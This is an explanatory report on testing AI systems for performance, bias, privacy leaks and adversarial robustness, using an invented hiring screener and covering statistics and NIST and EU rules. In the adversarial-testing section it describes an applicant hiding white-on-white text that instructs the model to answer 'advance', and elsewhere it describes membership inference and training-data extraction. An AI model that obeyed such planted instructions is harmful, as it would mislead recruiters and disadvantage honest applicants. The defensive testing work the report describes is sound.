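# Bias, privacy and performance testing in a technical AI risk assessment

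## What a technical AI risk assessment is and what each test adds

A technical AI risk assessment uses tests of an AI system to judge what harm its use could do, how likely and how severe that harm would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. Developers assess a system before they release it, and organisations that buy or adapt one assess it before they use it. Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of test. Performance testing measures how often a system does its intended task correctly in ordinary use and what kinds of error it makes. Bias analysis tests whether its decisions or errors differ between groups of people. A privacy audit tests what it reveals about people whose data it was trained on or can access. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers try to make the system fail or cause harm.

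This report uses one example throughout, and everything in it, including the figures, is invented. An employer has a screener for job applications. The screener is built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to carry out language tasks. The employer has fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further, on applications from past years. For each new application, the screener gives a recruiter one of two recommendations, "advance" or "do not advance", and the recruiter decides. The applicant has the most to lose but never uses the system.

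### Hazard, harm and risk

The vocabulary of risk assessment comes from safety engineering, which aims to prevent aircraft, power stations and other dangerous machinery from hurting people. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, defines a hazard as a condition that can result in a system producing harm. Harm is damage to health, property or someone's livelihood. Likelihood is the chance that the hazard leads to harm, severity is how bad the harm would be, and risk combines the two.

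Suppose the screener's data on past applications includes very few people who changed career in their forties. This gap is a hazard. It leads to harm, in this case the lost chance of a job, only when a qualified career-changer applies, the screener returns "do not advance" and the recruiter accepts that result.

The main sources agree on what risk means. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in *Framing Risk* (2023) as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same definition. But the report defines a hazard more broadly than Khlaaf does, as "any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of past disasters and their lessons for AI, agrees with Khlaaf that hazards are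 conditions of the system that may lead to accidents and losses. This narrower definition is more useful to a tester, who can look for a condition, such as a gap in the training data, before it has harmed any applicant.

To compare hazards, Khlaaf adapts a scoring scheme from a US military standard. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). In one example, a skin-cancer classifier may miss cancers on non-white skin because its training images did not properly represent some groups of patients. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B (critical and probable). The grades are coarse. In another example, "occasional" covers every probability between one in a thousand and one in ten.

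The career-changer hazard would probably earn a 2 for severity, since the scheme puts consequential errors that affect many individuals in that category. Nobody can work out the letter for likelihood by reasoning alone. Engineers know how often a mechanical part fails because they have records of such failures. Khlaaf points out that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, and treats estimating likelihoods as an open problem outside the paper's scope. Testing the model's behaviour is the most direct way to fill that gap, and much of a technical assessment consists of replacing the letter with a measured rate.

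### Borrowed words, loosely used

More broadly, Khlaaf complains that AI researchers have adopted the terms of safety engineering and cybersecurity without the practices behind them. They often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, and they confuse risk assessment, which identifies and evaluates the risks of a system, with risk management, the continuous process by which an organisation handles all its risks. Khlaaf argues that this matters because a word such as "safe" implies a certain rigour, and people who rely on the word will assume that the work behind it was rigorous.

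An AI system can cause harm even when it meets its specification perfectly. If an employer wants applicants who resemble its current staff, for example, a flawless screening system will find them and put everyone else at a disadvantage. Safety engineers look for this kind of harm as well as for failures, but much AI work treats a system as safe if it does what its makers intended.

"Red teaming" also means different things in different fields. In cybersecurity, it is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect an intruder and respond. In AI, it has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, which Khlaaf would rather call boundary or stress testing. The AI usage has since settled, and Bengio and colleagues define red-teaming as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. If an assessment reports that a model was red-teamed, that does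 not necessarily mean anyone checked whether the organisation would notice a real attack.

Khlaaf also objects that most assessments examine a system's general properties and ignore the conditions of its use. An automated car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on a city street, and aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs, never "generic" vehicles. Khlaaf proposes defining an operational design domain, a written description of the conditions in which the system should work properly. For the screener, it would name the kinds of job, the languages of the applications and the role of the recruiter. The recruiter's role needs careful definition because Khlaaf's list of roles for a human in the loop includes both correcting a system's errors and being a "warm body", and a recruiter with four hundred applications to clear by Friday could easily shift from the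 first role to the second.

Khlaaf's position paper gives examples of misuse but doesn't count the assessments that went wrong because of it. Later work makes similar criticisms. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examined safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, and concluded that AI developers and researchers had borrowed the term but departed from the method. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that trial flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) repeat that no standard method exists for assessing "general" safety.

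*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) accepts that many technical fields within AI safety count as safety engineering, but objects that defining the whole subject that way would exclude some of its projects. This objection applies only weakly to an assessment of one system in one use, which is close to what safety engineers have always done. The criticism from Feakins and colleagues applies more strongly, because an assessor with only test results on a finished product has only part of a case for its safety.

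### Model and system, test and audit

The model is the trained network. The system is the model plus its prompts, data sources, filters, interface and human users. For the screener, the system includes the standing instructions that accompany each application, the software that extracts text from an uploaded CV, the page that displays the advice, and the recruiter.

The model and the system built around it can fail separately. The fine-tuned model might be able to reproduce a paragraph from an old cover letter, while the interface shows only "advance" or "do not advance". Testers using the recruiter's page would find no leak, but anyone who obtained a copy of the model could still extract the text. Conversely, the software might scramble two-column CVs before they reach the model, and testers who feed the model clean text would miss the problem. A test result is of little use without knowing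 whether the testers examined the model or the whole system.

A test is a measurement consisting of a set of inputs, a procedure and a result. An audit examines a system, and often the tests behind it, against stated criteria, and its value depends heavily on who does it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors, or at least internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, because independent review can reduce internal biases and conflicts of interest. The employer's engineers can test their own screener well, but they are badly placed to audit it. The term "privacy audit" is an exception because it covers the tests themselves, whoever runs them.

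### Four questions and what each one catches

Performance testing checks how the system usually behaves. If the screener ignores any job listed as "2019 to present" because most of the past applications gave an end date, it will turn down qualified people of every background at the same rate. A bias analysis would find no gap between groups, no private data would have leaked, and an attacker would have no reason to look there. Testers can find the fault only by counting right and wrong advice on ordinary applications, which requires a sound definition of "right". NIST's *Measure*, a playbook of suggested actions, lists "hireability" among the qualities that developers can't observe directly and replace with an indicator. If the screener learned from earlier recruiters' choices, a high score shows that it agrees with those recruiters but doesn't establish that they chose well.

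Bias analysis measures how errors are distributed across groups, because a system can have excellent average results even when one group bears most of the errors. For example, the screener might be nearly always right except about applicants with degrees from abroad. If they make up a small part of the pool, their results barely affect the overall error rate. Khlaaf's skin-cancer classifier has the same defect. Detecting it requires calculating results for each group separately, and there are several competing ways to compare them.

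A privacy audit checks what the system reveals about individuals. Models sometimes respond more confidently to records from their training data than to new ones. In an attack called membership inference, someone who has a colleague's CV could submit it to the screener and work out from the model's confidence that the colleague once applied to this employer. Performance and bias tests could miss this leak, because the screener's advice may still be correct for everyone and equally accurate for all groups. A red team trying to change that advice would have no reason to notice the leak either.

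Adversarial testing examines how the system behaves when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. For example, a job applicant could add white text on a white page, invisible to the recruiter, that instructs the model to answer "advance". A performance test built from honest applications would not reveal whether this trick works, and neither would a bias test that compares groups or a privacy test that looks for leaks. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one because it shows only that these testers did not succeed with these methods.

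The four kinds of test overlap more than the examples suggest. Getting a model to reproduce its training data is both a privacy failure and an attack, and NIST's playbook mentions the theft of training data under security. An assessment team has to assign that test to someone, or the privacy specialists and the red team may each assume the other will run it.

### Where the tests sit in NIST's framework

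NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Its four functions are Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (establishing the context and possible impacts), Measure (analysing and tracking risks) and Manage (prioritising risks and deciding what to do about them, including whether deployment should go ahead). The four kinds of test belong to Measure, which NIST divides into numbered subcategories.

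| Kind of test | Question | Place in Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Performance testing | How does the system usually behave? | 2.3, performance in conditions similar to deployment; 2.5, validity and reliability |
| Bias analysis | Who bears its errors? | 2.11, fairness and bias |
| Privacy audit | What does it reveal about individuals? | 2.10, privacy risk |
| Adversarial testing | What happens when someone tries to break it? | 2.7, security and resilience |

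Subcategory 2.6, on safety, draws on several of these and requires that the remaining risk not exceed the organisation's tolerance, the most risk it has decided to accept. NIST does not specify what that tolerance should be. The entries also give little detail about method. The one on bias calls for fairness to be evaluated and the results documented, but it doesn't name a measure or a limit, and the playbook lists measures to choose from. Subcategory 1.1 also requires the organisation to document the risks it will not or cannot measure.

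The framework is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, so the wording and numbering of the 2023 version may change.

### Reading an error rate

Almost every test result includes two rates and a range, illustrated here with small numbers. An invented photo checker, unrelated to the screener, accepts or rejects portraits for identity cards. Its testers collect 30 photos, of which 20 meet the rules and 10 do not. The checker accepts 18 of the photos that meet the rules and 2 of those that do not.

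The true positive rate is the share of cases the system should accept that it does accept, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of cases it should reject that it accepts, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. NIST's playbook also refers to the false negative rate, which is 100% minus the true positive rate, here 10%. The screener produces a false positive when it advises the recruiter to advance an unsuitable applicant, and a false negative when it advises against advancing a suitable one.

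A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors of each kind the checker makes. The checker is right about 26 of the 30 photos, or 87%. A useless checker that accepted every photo, good or bad, would score 67% on the same photos, and 95% on a batch in which 95 of every 100 were good.

Another twenty photos might have given a different rate. A confidence interval is the range of true values compatible with a test result, given the sample size. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97% for 18 out of 20. If testers repeatedly drew new samples and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. The interval narrows to between 85% and 93% for 180 out of 200, and to between 89% and 91% for 1,800 out of 2,000. Its width shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so ten times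 as many photos make it about three times narrower. The false positive rate was measured on only ten bad photos, and its interval runs from about 6% to 51%, so the checker might stop nearly all bad photos or only about half of them.

The interval accounts only for random variation in which photos were selected. If all 2,000 photos came from one well-lit studio, the interval would be just as narrow, but it would not show how the checker handles a photo taken on a phone in a kitchen.

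## Choosing the questions and the tolerances before testing

Before testing, the assessors describe the system's use and the people it affects, list the harms that could follow, and turn each harm into a question they can answer by measurement. They then choose a test, arrange the access it needs, and set a sample size and a tolerance, which is the largest error, gap or leak they will accept.

### From a use to a list of harms

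A draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (iTeh Standards), defines a system's intended purpose as the use described in its instructions, technical documents, promotional material and statements. If the employer's personnel department tells hiring managers that the screener suits every vacancy, the assessors have to test it for every vacancy. They also have to consider foreseeable misuse, which the draft says can be unintentional. For example, a tired recruiter might accept every recommendation without reading it, or a manager might run the screener on current staff to choose whom to promote.

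The people affected include this year's applicants, past applicants whose details are in the training data, and the referees named in that data. Under the draft, assessors also identify which groups are vulnerable, meaning more exposed to risk because of their circumstances or a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. Those circumstances can be temporary, and the draft's examples include job loss, so many applicants for any job would count as vulnerable. Where assessors can't consult affected people directly, advocacy groups or independent experts can represent them.

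The list of harms should include some that leave no visible damage. Under the draft, interference with a fundamental right counts as harm even if the person loses nothing and never finds out. By that definition, an outsider who learns from the screener that a colleague once applied for a job has harmed the colleague, even if the outsider tells no one.

### From a harm to a test

To measure a harm such as "the screener is unfair to women", assessors need to restate it as a question like "Among suitable applicants, by how many percentage points does the share advised to advance differ between women and men?" This wording requires them to decide who counts as suitable, who makes that judgement and which groups to compare. It also shows what data they need, here the sex of each applicant.

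The choice of test depends on how much access the testers have. Testers who can see only the outputs submit applications and read the advice, as a recruiter would, which lets them count errors and try manipulated applications. With the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, they can run the model without the interface, see the probability it assigns to each answer and calculate which changes to an application would reverse the advice. With the training data, they can check whether a sentence the model produces came from a real cover letter.

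One privacy test requires access to the training data before the model is trained, because auditors must plant artificial records in it, called canaries. A canary might be an application from an invented person with an invented reference number. After training, the auditors attempt extraction, which means trying to get the model to output the canary's content. If the employer has already fine-tuned the model without canaries, it must train the model again or settle for a different test.

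The table sets out the plan for the screener, with invented tolerances.

| Possible harm | Question | Access needed | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people lose the chance of a job, or unsuitable ones take up interviews | How often is the advice right? | Outputs, and applications with known right answers | Accuracy of at least 80% |
| One group bears more of the errors | How far does the true positive rate differ between groups? | The same, plus each applicant's group | A gap of at most 5 percentage points |
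| Text from past applications leaks | What share of canaries can auditors extract? | Training data before training, then the model | At most 0.5% |
| Applicants trick the screener | What share of manipulated applications succeeds? | Outputs | At most 5% |

### Setting the tolerances

A tolerance is easier to judge when it is stated as a number of people. At 80% accuracy, 200 of every 1,000 applicants get the wrong advice. If 1,000 suitable people apply from each of two groups, a gap of 5 percentage points means the screener turns down 50 more from one group than from the other.

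No outside authority sets these tolerances. NIST leaves them to each organisation, and *AI Risk Management* requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but gives no levels. It defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", and people can disagree about what those values allow. The employer could start from how often its recruiters make mistakes without the screener, then ask how serious each harm is and whether anyone can correct it. That reasoning would explain why the tolerance is ten times stricter for leaks than for manipulation, since a recruiter may notice at interview that an applicant is unsuitable, but nobody can take back a leaked cover letter.

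The assessors set the tolerances before testing because seeing the results would influence their choice. Someone who has just seen an accuracy of 78% can easily think of reasons why 75% is good enough. If the gap in true positive rates is too wide, they may come to prefer the gap in overall accuracy as the measure, or decide that a small group with poor results is too small to report. Testers can also keep adding cases and stop when the figure happens to pass. Any of these choices might be reasonable if made in advance, but making them after seeing the results can turn almost any result into a pass.

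A tolerance chosen before the assessors have seen the results can still turn out to be a bad one, and they may have to change it. If they do, they should record the old value, the new value and the reason, and test again on fresh data.

### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

There are two ways to test a gap between groups, and they can give opposite results on the same data. The photo checker for identity cards, also an invented example, illustrates this more simply than the screener. To find out whether it treats people who wear head coverings differently, its testers collect 50 photos of people with head coverings and 50 of people without, all of which meet the rules. The checker accepts 45 of the photos without head coverings (90%) and 44 of those with them (88%), a gap of 2 percentage points.

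A difference test looks for evidence of a problem. It assumes that there is no gap and asks whether the data contradict that assumption. For acceptance rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n photos, the standard error of the gap (its typical random variation from sample to sample) is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

which here is about 6.3 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, from about −10 to +14 points. Zero lies inside the interval, so the difference test finds no significant gap and the checker passes.

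An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the system passes only if the data rule this out. In the usual method, called two one-sided tests, the testers calculate a 90% interval for the gap and check that it lies entirely within the tolerance. They use 90% because they test each direction separately, with a 5% chance of error in each. With a tolerance of 5 points, the interval must fit between −5 and +5. The checker's interval runs from about −8 to +12, so it fails.

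Now suppose the testers collect 2,000 photos from each group and get the same two rates. The 95% interval narrows to between 0.1 and 3.9 points. It no longer includes zero, so the difference test detects a gap. The 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points, which is inside the tolerance, so the checker passes the equivalence test. Both results have reversed, and the new ones are more informative because they show that there is probably a gap and that it is smaller than the tolerance.

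A developer whose system only has to pass a difference test therefore has a reason to test as little as possible. "We found no significant bias" may mean that the system is fair or that the sample, perhaps only fifty photos, was too small to reveal the bias. Failing an equivalence test on a small sample doesn't prove bias either. If the whole confidence interval for the gap lies beyond the tolerance, the gap is too large, but if the interval crosses the tolerance, the testers need more data.

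The same logic applies to limits in one direction, such as a minimum accuracy of 80%. A system that gets 164 of 200 cases right scores 82%, but its 95% interval, by Wilson's method, runs from 76% to 87%, so the result doesn't establish that the true accuracy is above 80%.

### How many cases

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. If the checker's true rates were 90% for one group and 80% for the other, a difference test with 50 photos per group would detect the gap only about 29% of the time. About 200 photos per group would raise the power to 80%, a common target.

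In an equivalence test, power is the chance that a system with an acceptable gap passes. If both true rates are 90% and the tolerance is 5 points, the testers need about 620 photos per group for 80% power. If the true gap is 2 points, they need about 1,350 per group, because the gap is closer to the tolerance.

Testing the screener would take many more applications than these figures suggest, because only suitable applicants count towards a true positive rate. If one applicant in four is suitable, finding 620 suitable people in a group means collecting about 2,500 applications from that group and having someone judge each one. If a group sends eighty applications a year, this kind of test cannot show that the gap is under 5 points. The assessors should then record the gap as undetermined and look for other evidence.

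Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. A difference test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no gap. With twenty independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the twenty must meet a 0.25% level. But this also makes real gaps harder to detect, so a developer could make a biased system look better by adding pointless comparisons and then correcting for them.

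The error to worry about in an equivalence test is concluding that a gap is within tolerance when it isn't. If the system must pass every comparison, the assessors don't need to correct for the number of tests, because a system with an excessive gap in one comparison has at most a 5% chance of passing that comparison. But an acceptable system may also fail. With 80% power in each of ten independent comparisons, it passes all ten only about 11% of the time. Assessors who want to compare ten groups therefore need larger samples, and they should choose the groups before they see any results.

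For rare failures, auditors can use the rule of three, which says that if n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. When the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still reasonably possible, which is close to 3/n when p is small. If the auditors extract none of 100 canaries, the true extraction rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%, six times the employer's tolerance. To support a limit of 0.5%, they need about 600 canaries with no extractions, or about 950 with one.

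If testers submitted 60 manipulated applications and none of the manipulations worked, the same rule would support the 5% limit on manipulation, but only for the kinds of attack they tried. The trials also have to be independent, and sixty applications that use the same trick under different names are closer to one trial than to sixty.

### What the law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, makes much of this preparation a legal duty for high-risk systems, including those used in employment. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a European standard on quality management, gives an in-house system for internal use as an example of putting a system into service, so an employer that builds a screener for its own use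 counts as a provider.

Four articles matter most here:

- *Article 9* (European Commission) requires providers to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, until the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, is acceptable. They must test the system before it goes into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or information to users.
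- Article 10 covers data. As Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, describe it, providers must examine their training, validation and test data for possible bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to people who try to manipulate the system.
- Article 27 requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. It applies mainly to public bodies and private providers of public services, so it would cover a city council's screener but not usually a private company's.

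None of these articles contains a figure like the employer's 5 points. Other rules relevant to the screener include New York City's prescribed formula for bias audits of hiring tools and the test in European data protection law for whether a model is anonymous.

Measuring a gap between ethnic groups requires data on ethnicity, which European law protects strictly. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and also covers other AI systems and models.

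The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the starting date for AI used in employment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

Late standards were one reason for the delay. The law presumes that a system meets the requirements that a harmonised standard covers if it conforms to that standard, which must be one the EU has requested and officially listed. According to the European Parliament briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only the quality management standard by October 2026. The standard on bias is still a draft, and Davis and Schmidt doubt that technical committees can settle what counts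 as fair.

The risk management standard is also still a draft. National standards bodies have been collecting comments on it, in Germany until 11 November 2026 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The iTeh Standards catalogue gives a publication date of 30 March 2027, eight months before the duties on employment systems begin. That date could slip. The quality management draft failed to win enough votes at the same stage and drew 1,288 comments, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

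## Performance testing: how often the system is right, and in what conditions

To test a system's performance, testers define what counts as a correct answer, collect cases that resemble real use, and run each case, preferably several times, keeping the system's instructions and settings the same. They then score the answers and report the result with its uncertainty.

Much of the recent guidance on these steps concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method. NIST released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as covering how to set objectives and select benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST's announcements list showed no final version as of early December 2026.

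A second guide, *Best Practice*, appeared in July 2026. It is the first practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes in nine countries and the EU. The AI Security Institute announced it in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide builds on NIST's draft and is meant for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results, and the employer has to do both for its screener.

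### Deciding what counts as right

The screener's advice is right if it advances a qualified applicant or turns down an unqualified one, so someone has to decide who is qualified. The easiest evidence to get is the record of whom past recruiters advanced, but a test based on that record would only measure how often the screener agrees with them. Later job performance is closer to what the employer cares about, but it is known only for the people the employer hired.

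A reasonable compromise is to have two experienced recruiters judge each application against written criteria, without seeing the screener's advice, and have a third settle disagreements. Reporting how often the first two disagree is also useful. If they disagree about one application in ten, the criteria are vague or the cases are hard, and a difference of one or two percentage points in accuracy between two versions of the screener is weak evidence that one is better.

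The network uses "construct" to mean the quality a test should measure. It advises evaluators to define the construct precisely before testing and to measure its components separately. For example, "qualified" could combine having the required licence, enough experience and good written English. A screener might judge licences perfectly and written English badly, and a single "qualified" label would hide the difference.

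### Building and running the test

The test applications should match the real ones in the kinds of job, the languages, the file formats and the share of applicants who are qualified. Testers sometimes collect equal numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants to save effort. The true and false positive rates remain valid, because testers calculate one among qualified applicants only and the other among unqualified applicants only. But accuracy depends on the share who are qualified, so the test result will be wrong for the real pool.

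The developers also need applications for trying out different instructions and settings, and these must be separate from the ones used for the final score. If they try thirty versions of the instructions and keep the one that scores best, some of its advantage will be luck with those particular applications. The network calls using the same data for both purposes one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It suggests three separate sets: two to five cases for first experiments, 70–80% of the data for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test. These percentages are a rule of thumb. Following them strictly would require between 6,700 and 10,000 applications in total to leave 2,000 for the final test, and the employer could reasonably tune on far fewer.

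Before the final run, the testers fix and record everything that could change the answers. For the screener, this means the model version, its standing instructions, the software that extracts text from CVs, and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers, because providers process requests in batches, which can affect the results. The network also warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities when run by different providers, for example because one stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory.

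Testers should decide how hard to work at getting good answers based on what they want to find out. They adjust a model's instructions until performance stops improving if they want to know what it could do at its best, but use the instructions a product will have in service if they want to know how it will perform. The employer needs the second kind of test, run through the page where recruiters upload applications.

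Testers start with a small trial run, then read the full records, especially those of the failures. A tester who finds that eight of ten wrongly rejected applications have two-column layouts has discovered a fault in the text extraction that the overall score could not reveal. The records also help testers catch accidental clues to the right answer. If the employer's old files have names such as "Smith_rejected.pdf" and the software passes the file name to the model, the screener can score well without assessing any applicants.

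### The screener's results

The employer tests the screener on 2,000 applications, of which 600 come from qualified people. All these figures are invented.

| | Advance | Do not advance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 460 | 140 | 600 |
| Unqualified | 140 | 1,260 | 1,400 |
| Total | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |

The advice is right for 1,720 applications (460 + 1,260), an accuracy of 86%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84.5% to 87.5%. The screener meets its tolerance of at least 80% accuracy, because the whole interval is above 80%.

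The true positive rate is 460 out of 600, or 76.7%, with an interval of about 73% to 80%. The false positive rate is 140 out of 1,400, or 10%. Precision, the share of advanced applicants who are qualified, is also 460 out of 600, or 76.7%. It equals the true positive rate only because the screener happens to make 140 false positives and 140 false negatives.

The screener passes even though it rejects nearly one in four qualified applicants. The assessors set no tolerance for the overall true positive rate, so they should report that rate prominently and set a tolerance for the next round of testing.

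The 86% also depends on how well the recruiters judged the applications. Suppose they mislabelled 5% of them. If their mistakes have nothing to do with the screener's, some correct advice counts as wrong, and the true accuracy a satisfies

0.95a + 0.05(1 − a) = 0.86

which gives 90%. But if the screener makes the same mistakes as the recruiters, perhaps because both undervalue an unfamiliar qualification, all of that 5% counts as right when it is wrong. The true accuracy is then 81%, barely above the tolerance. The confidence interval allows for neither possibility.

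### When accuracy and precision mislead

A screener that rejected every one of these applications would be 70% accurate, so a tolerance of 80% is less demanding than it sounds.

Precision depends on the share of applicants who are qualified. Suppose the employer advertises more widely and that share falls from 30% to 10%, while the screener's true and false positive rates stay the same. Of the next 2,000 applicants, 200 are qualified, and the screener advances about 153 of them. It also advances 10% of the 1,800 unqualified applicants, or 180 people. Precision drops to 46%, so more than half the people recruiters interview are unqualified. Accuracy rises to 89%, because the screener correctly rejects more unqualified people.

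High precision can also result from excessive caution. A screener that advanced only the ten most obviously qualified applicants could have a precision of 100% and a true positive rate under 2%. To illustrate the choice between the two measures, the network notes that one business might want to avoid missing strong candidates, while another might want to filter out underqualified ones. A performance report needs both figures and the number of applicants used to calculate each.

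### Calibration and the decision threshold

The screener bases each piece of advice on a probability, which testers can see if they have the model's weights. If it advances everyone whose probability is above 50%, its decision threshold is 50%. Lowering the threshold advances more people who should advance and more who shouldn't, so the true and false positive rates both rise.

A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. If a calibrated screener gives each applicant in a group a 70% chance of being qualified, about 70% of them are. To check calibration, testers group the applications by predicted probability and compare the average prediction in each group with the share who are qualified. They can't assume a screener is calibrated, because a model's probability of producing the word "advance" may not match the applicant's probability of being qualified.

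A useful system needs more than good calibration. On the employer's test, where 30% of applicants are qualified, a screener that gave every applicant a 30% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose between them. Testers therefore also measure discrimination, which in statistics means how well the probabilities separate the qualified from the unqualified.

With calibrated probabilities, the best threshold follows from the cost of each kind of error. Take an applicant with probability p of being qualified. Advancing this person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of interviewing someone unqualified. Turning the person down has an expected cost of p × M, where M is the cost of missing someone qualified. Advancing is the cheaper choice when

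p > F / (F + M)

If missing a qualified applicant is three times as bad as interviewing an unqualified one, the threshold should be 25%. A 50% threshold gives the two errors equal weight, even if nobody at the employer chose that weighting.

The assessors have to supply the costs used in the formula. The employer pays for a wasted interview, but the applicant bears most of the loss from a missed chance, so an employer that counts only its own costs will set the threshold too high. The assessors should choose the threshold using the tuning data, because trying every threshold on the final 2,000 applications and reporting the best result would make the screener look better than it is.

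### Accuracy on these questions, or on questions like them

An employer tests a screener on past applicants but wants to know how it will treat future ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) proposed treating the questions in a language-model test as a sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) formally distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it.

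In a hypothetical example, a model always answers the same 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, because another run would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is less certain, because a different 100 questions might have been easier or harder. The 95% interval for generalized accuracy runs from about 71% to 87%.

More generally, suppose testers run each of n questions K times. Let B be the variance between questions, which reflects how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to another, and W the variance within questions, which reflects how much its results change when it answers the same question again. The standard errors are then

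benchmark accuracy: √[W / (nK)]

generalized accuracy: √[B/n + W/(nK)]

Extra runs reduce only the part that contains W. For the perfectly consistent model, W is zero, so running the test five times does not reduce the standard error. If the model instead had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, B would be zero, and five runs would reduce the standard error of generalized accuracy from 4 points to 1.8, as much as collecting 400 new questions would.

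### What a mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues recommend estimating these quantities with a generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM. This is a statistical model of the test results, separate from the AI models under test. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) gives a simple example, from a comparison in which several language models answered yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. If p is the probability of a given response from model i to question j about paper k, then

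log[p / (1 − p)] = α + βᵢ + γⱼ + rₖ

The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, so adding effects never produces a probability above 100%. On the right, α is a baseline, βᵢ is the effect of the language model and γⱼ is the effect of the question. These are fixed effects, estimated individually. rₖ is a random effect. The GLMM treats the papers as draws from a normal distribution and estimates how widely they vary. It is called "mixed" because it has both fixed and random effects.

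Answers about the same paper tend to resemble each other, so they are not independent evidence. The random effect accounts for this. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) likewise uses a random effect for each prompt, because its testers ran the same prompts repeatedly under different conditions.

Four of the models in *Beyond State-of-the-Art* showed no significant difference from the baseline, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This result doesn't establish that the four are as good as the baseline, because it came from a test for differences, and using a generalized linear mixed model doesn't change that.

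Keller and colleagues applied their approach to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (which covers several languages). They compared it with two simpler methods. One divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. The other, which they call regression-free, also averages the scores but accounts for repeated runs on each question.

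According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, all three methods gave similar accuracy estimates on GPQA-Diamond but different confidence intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the simplest method's intervals were much too wide. For generalized accuracy, its intervals were valid, but the regression-free method's were narrower and the GLMM's were narrowest. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. When a buyer sees one model ranked above another, the difference may therefore be real on the benchmark's questions but weak evidence of a difference on similar ones.

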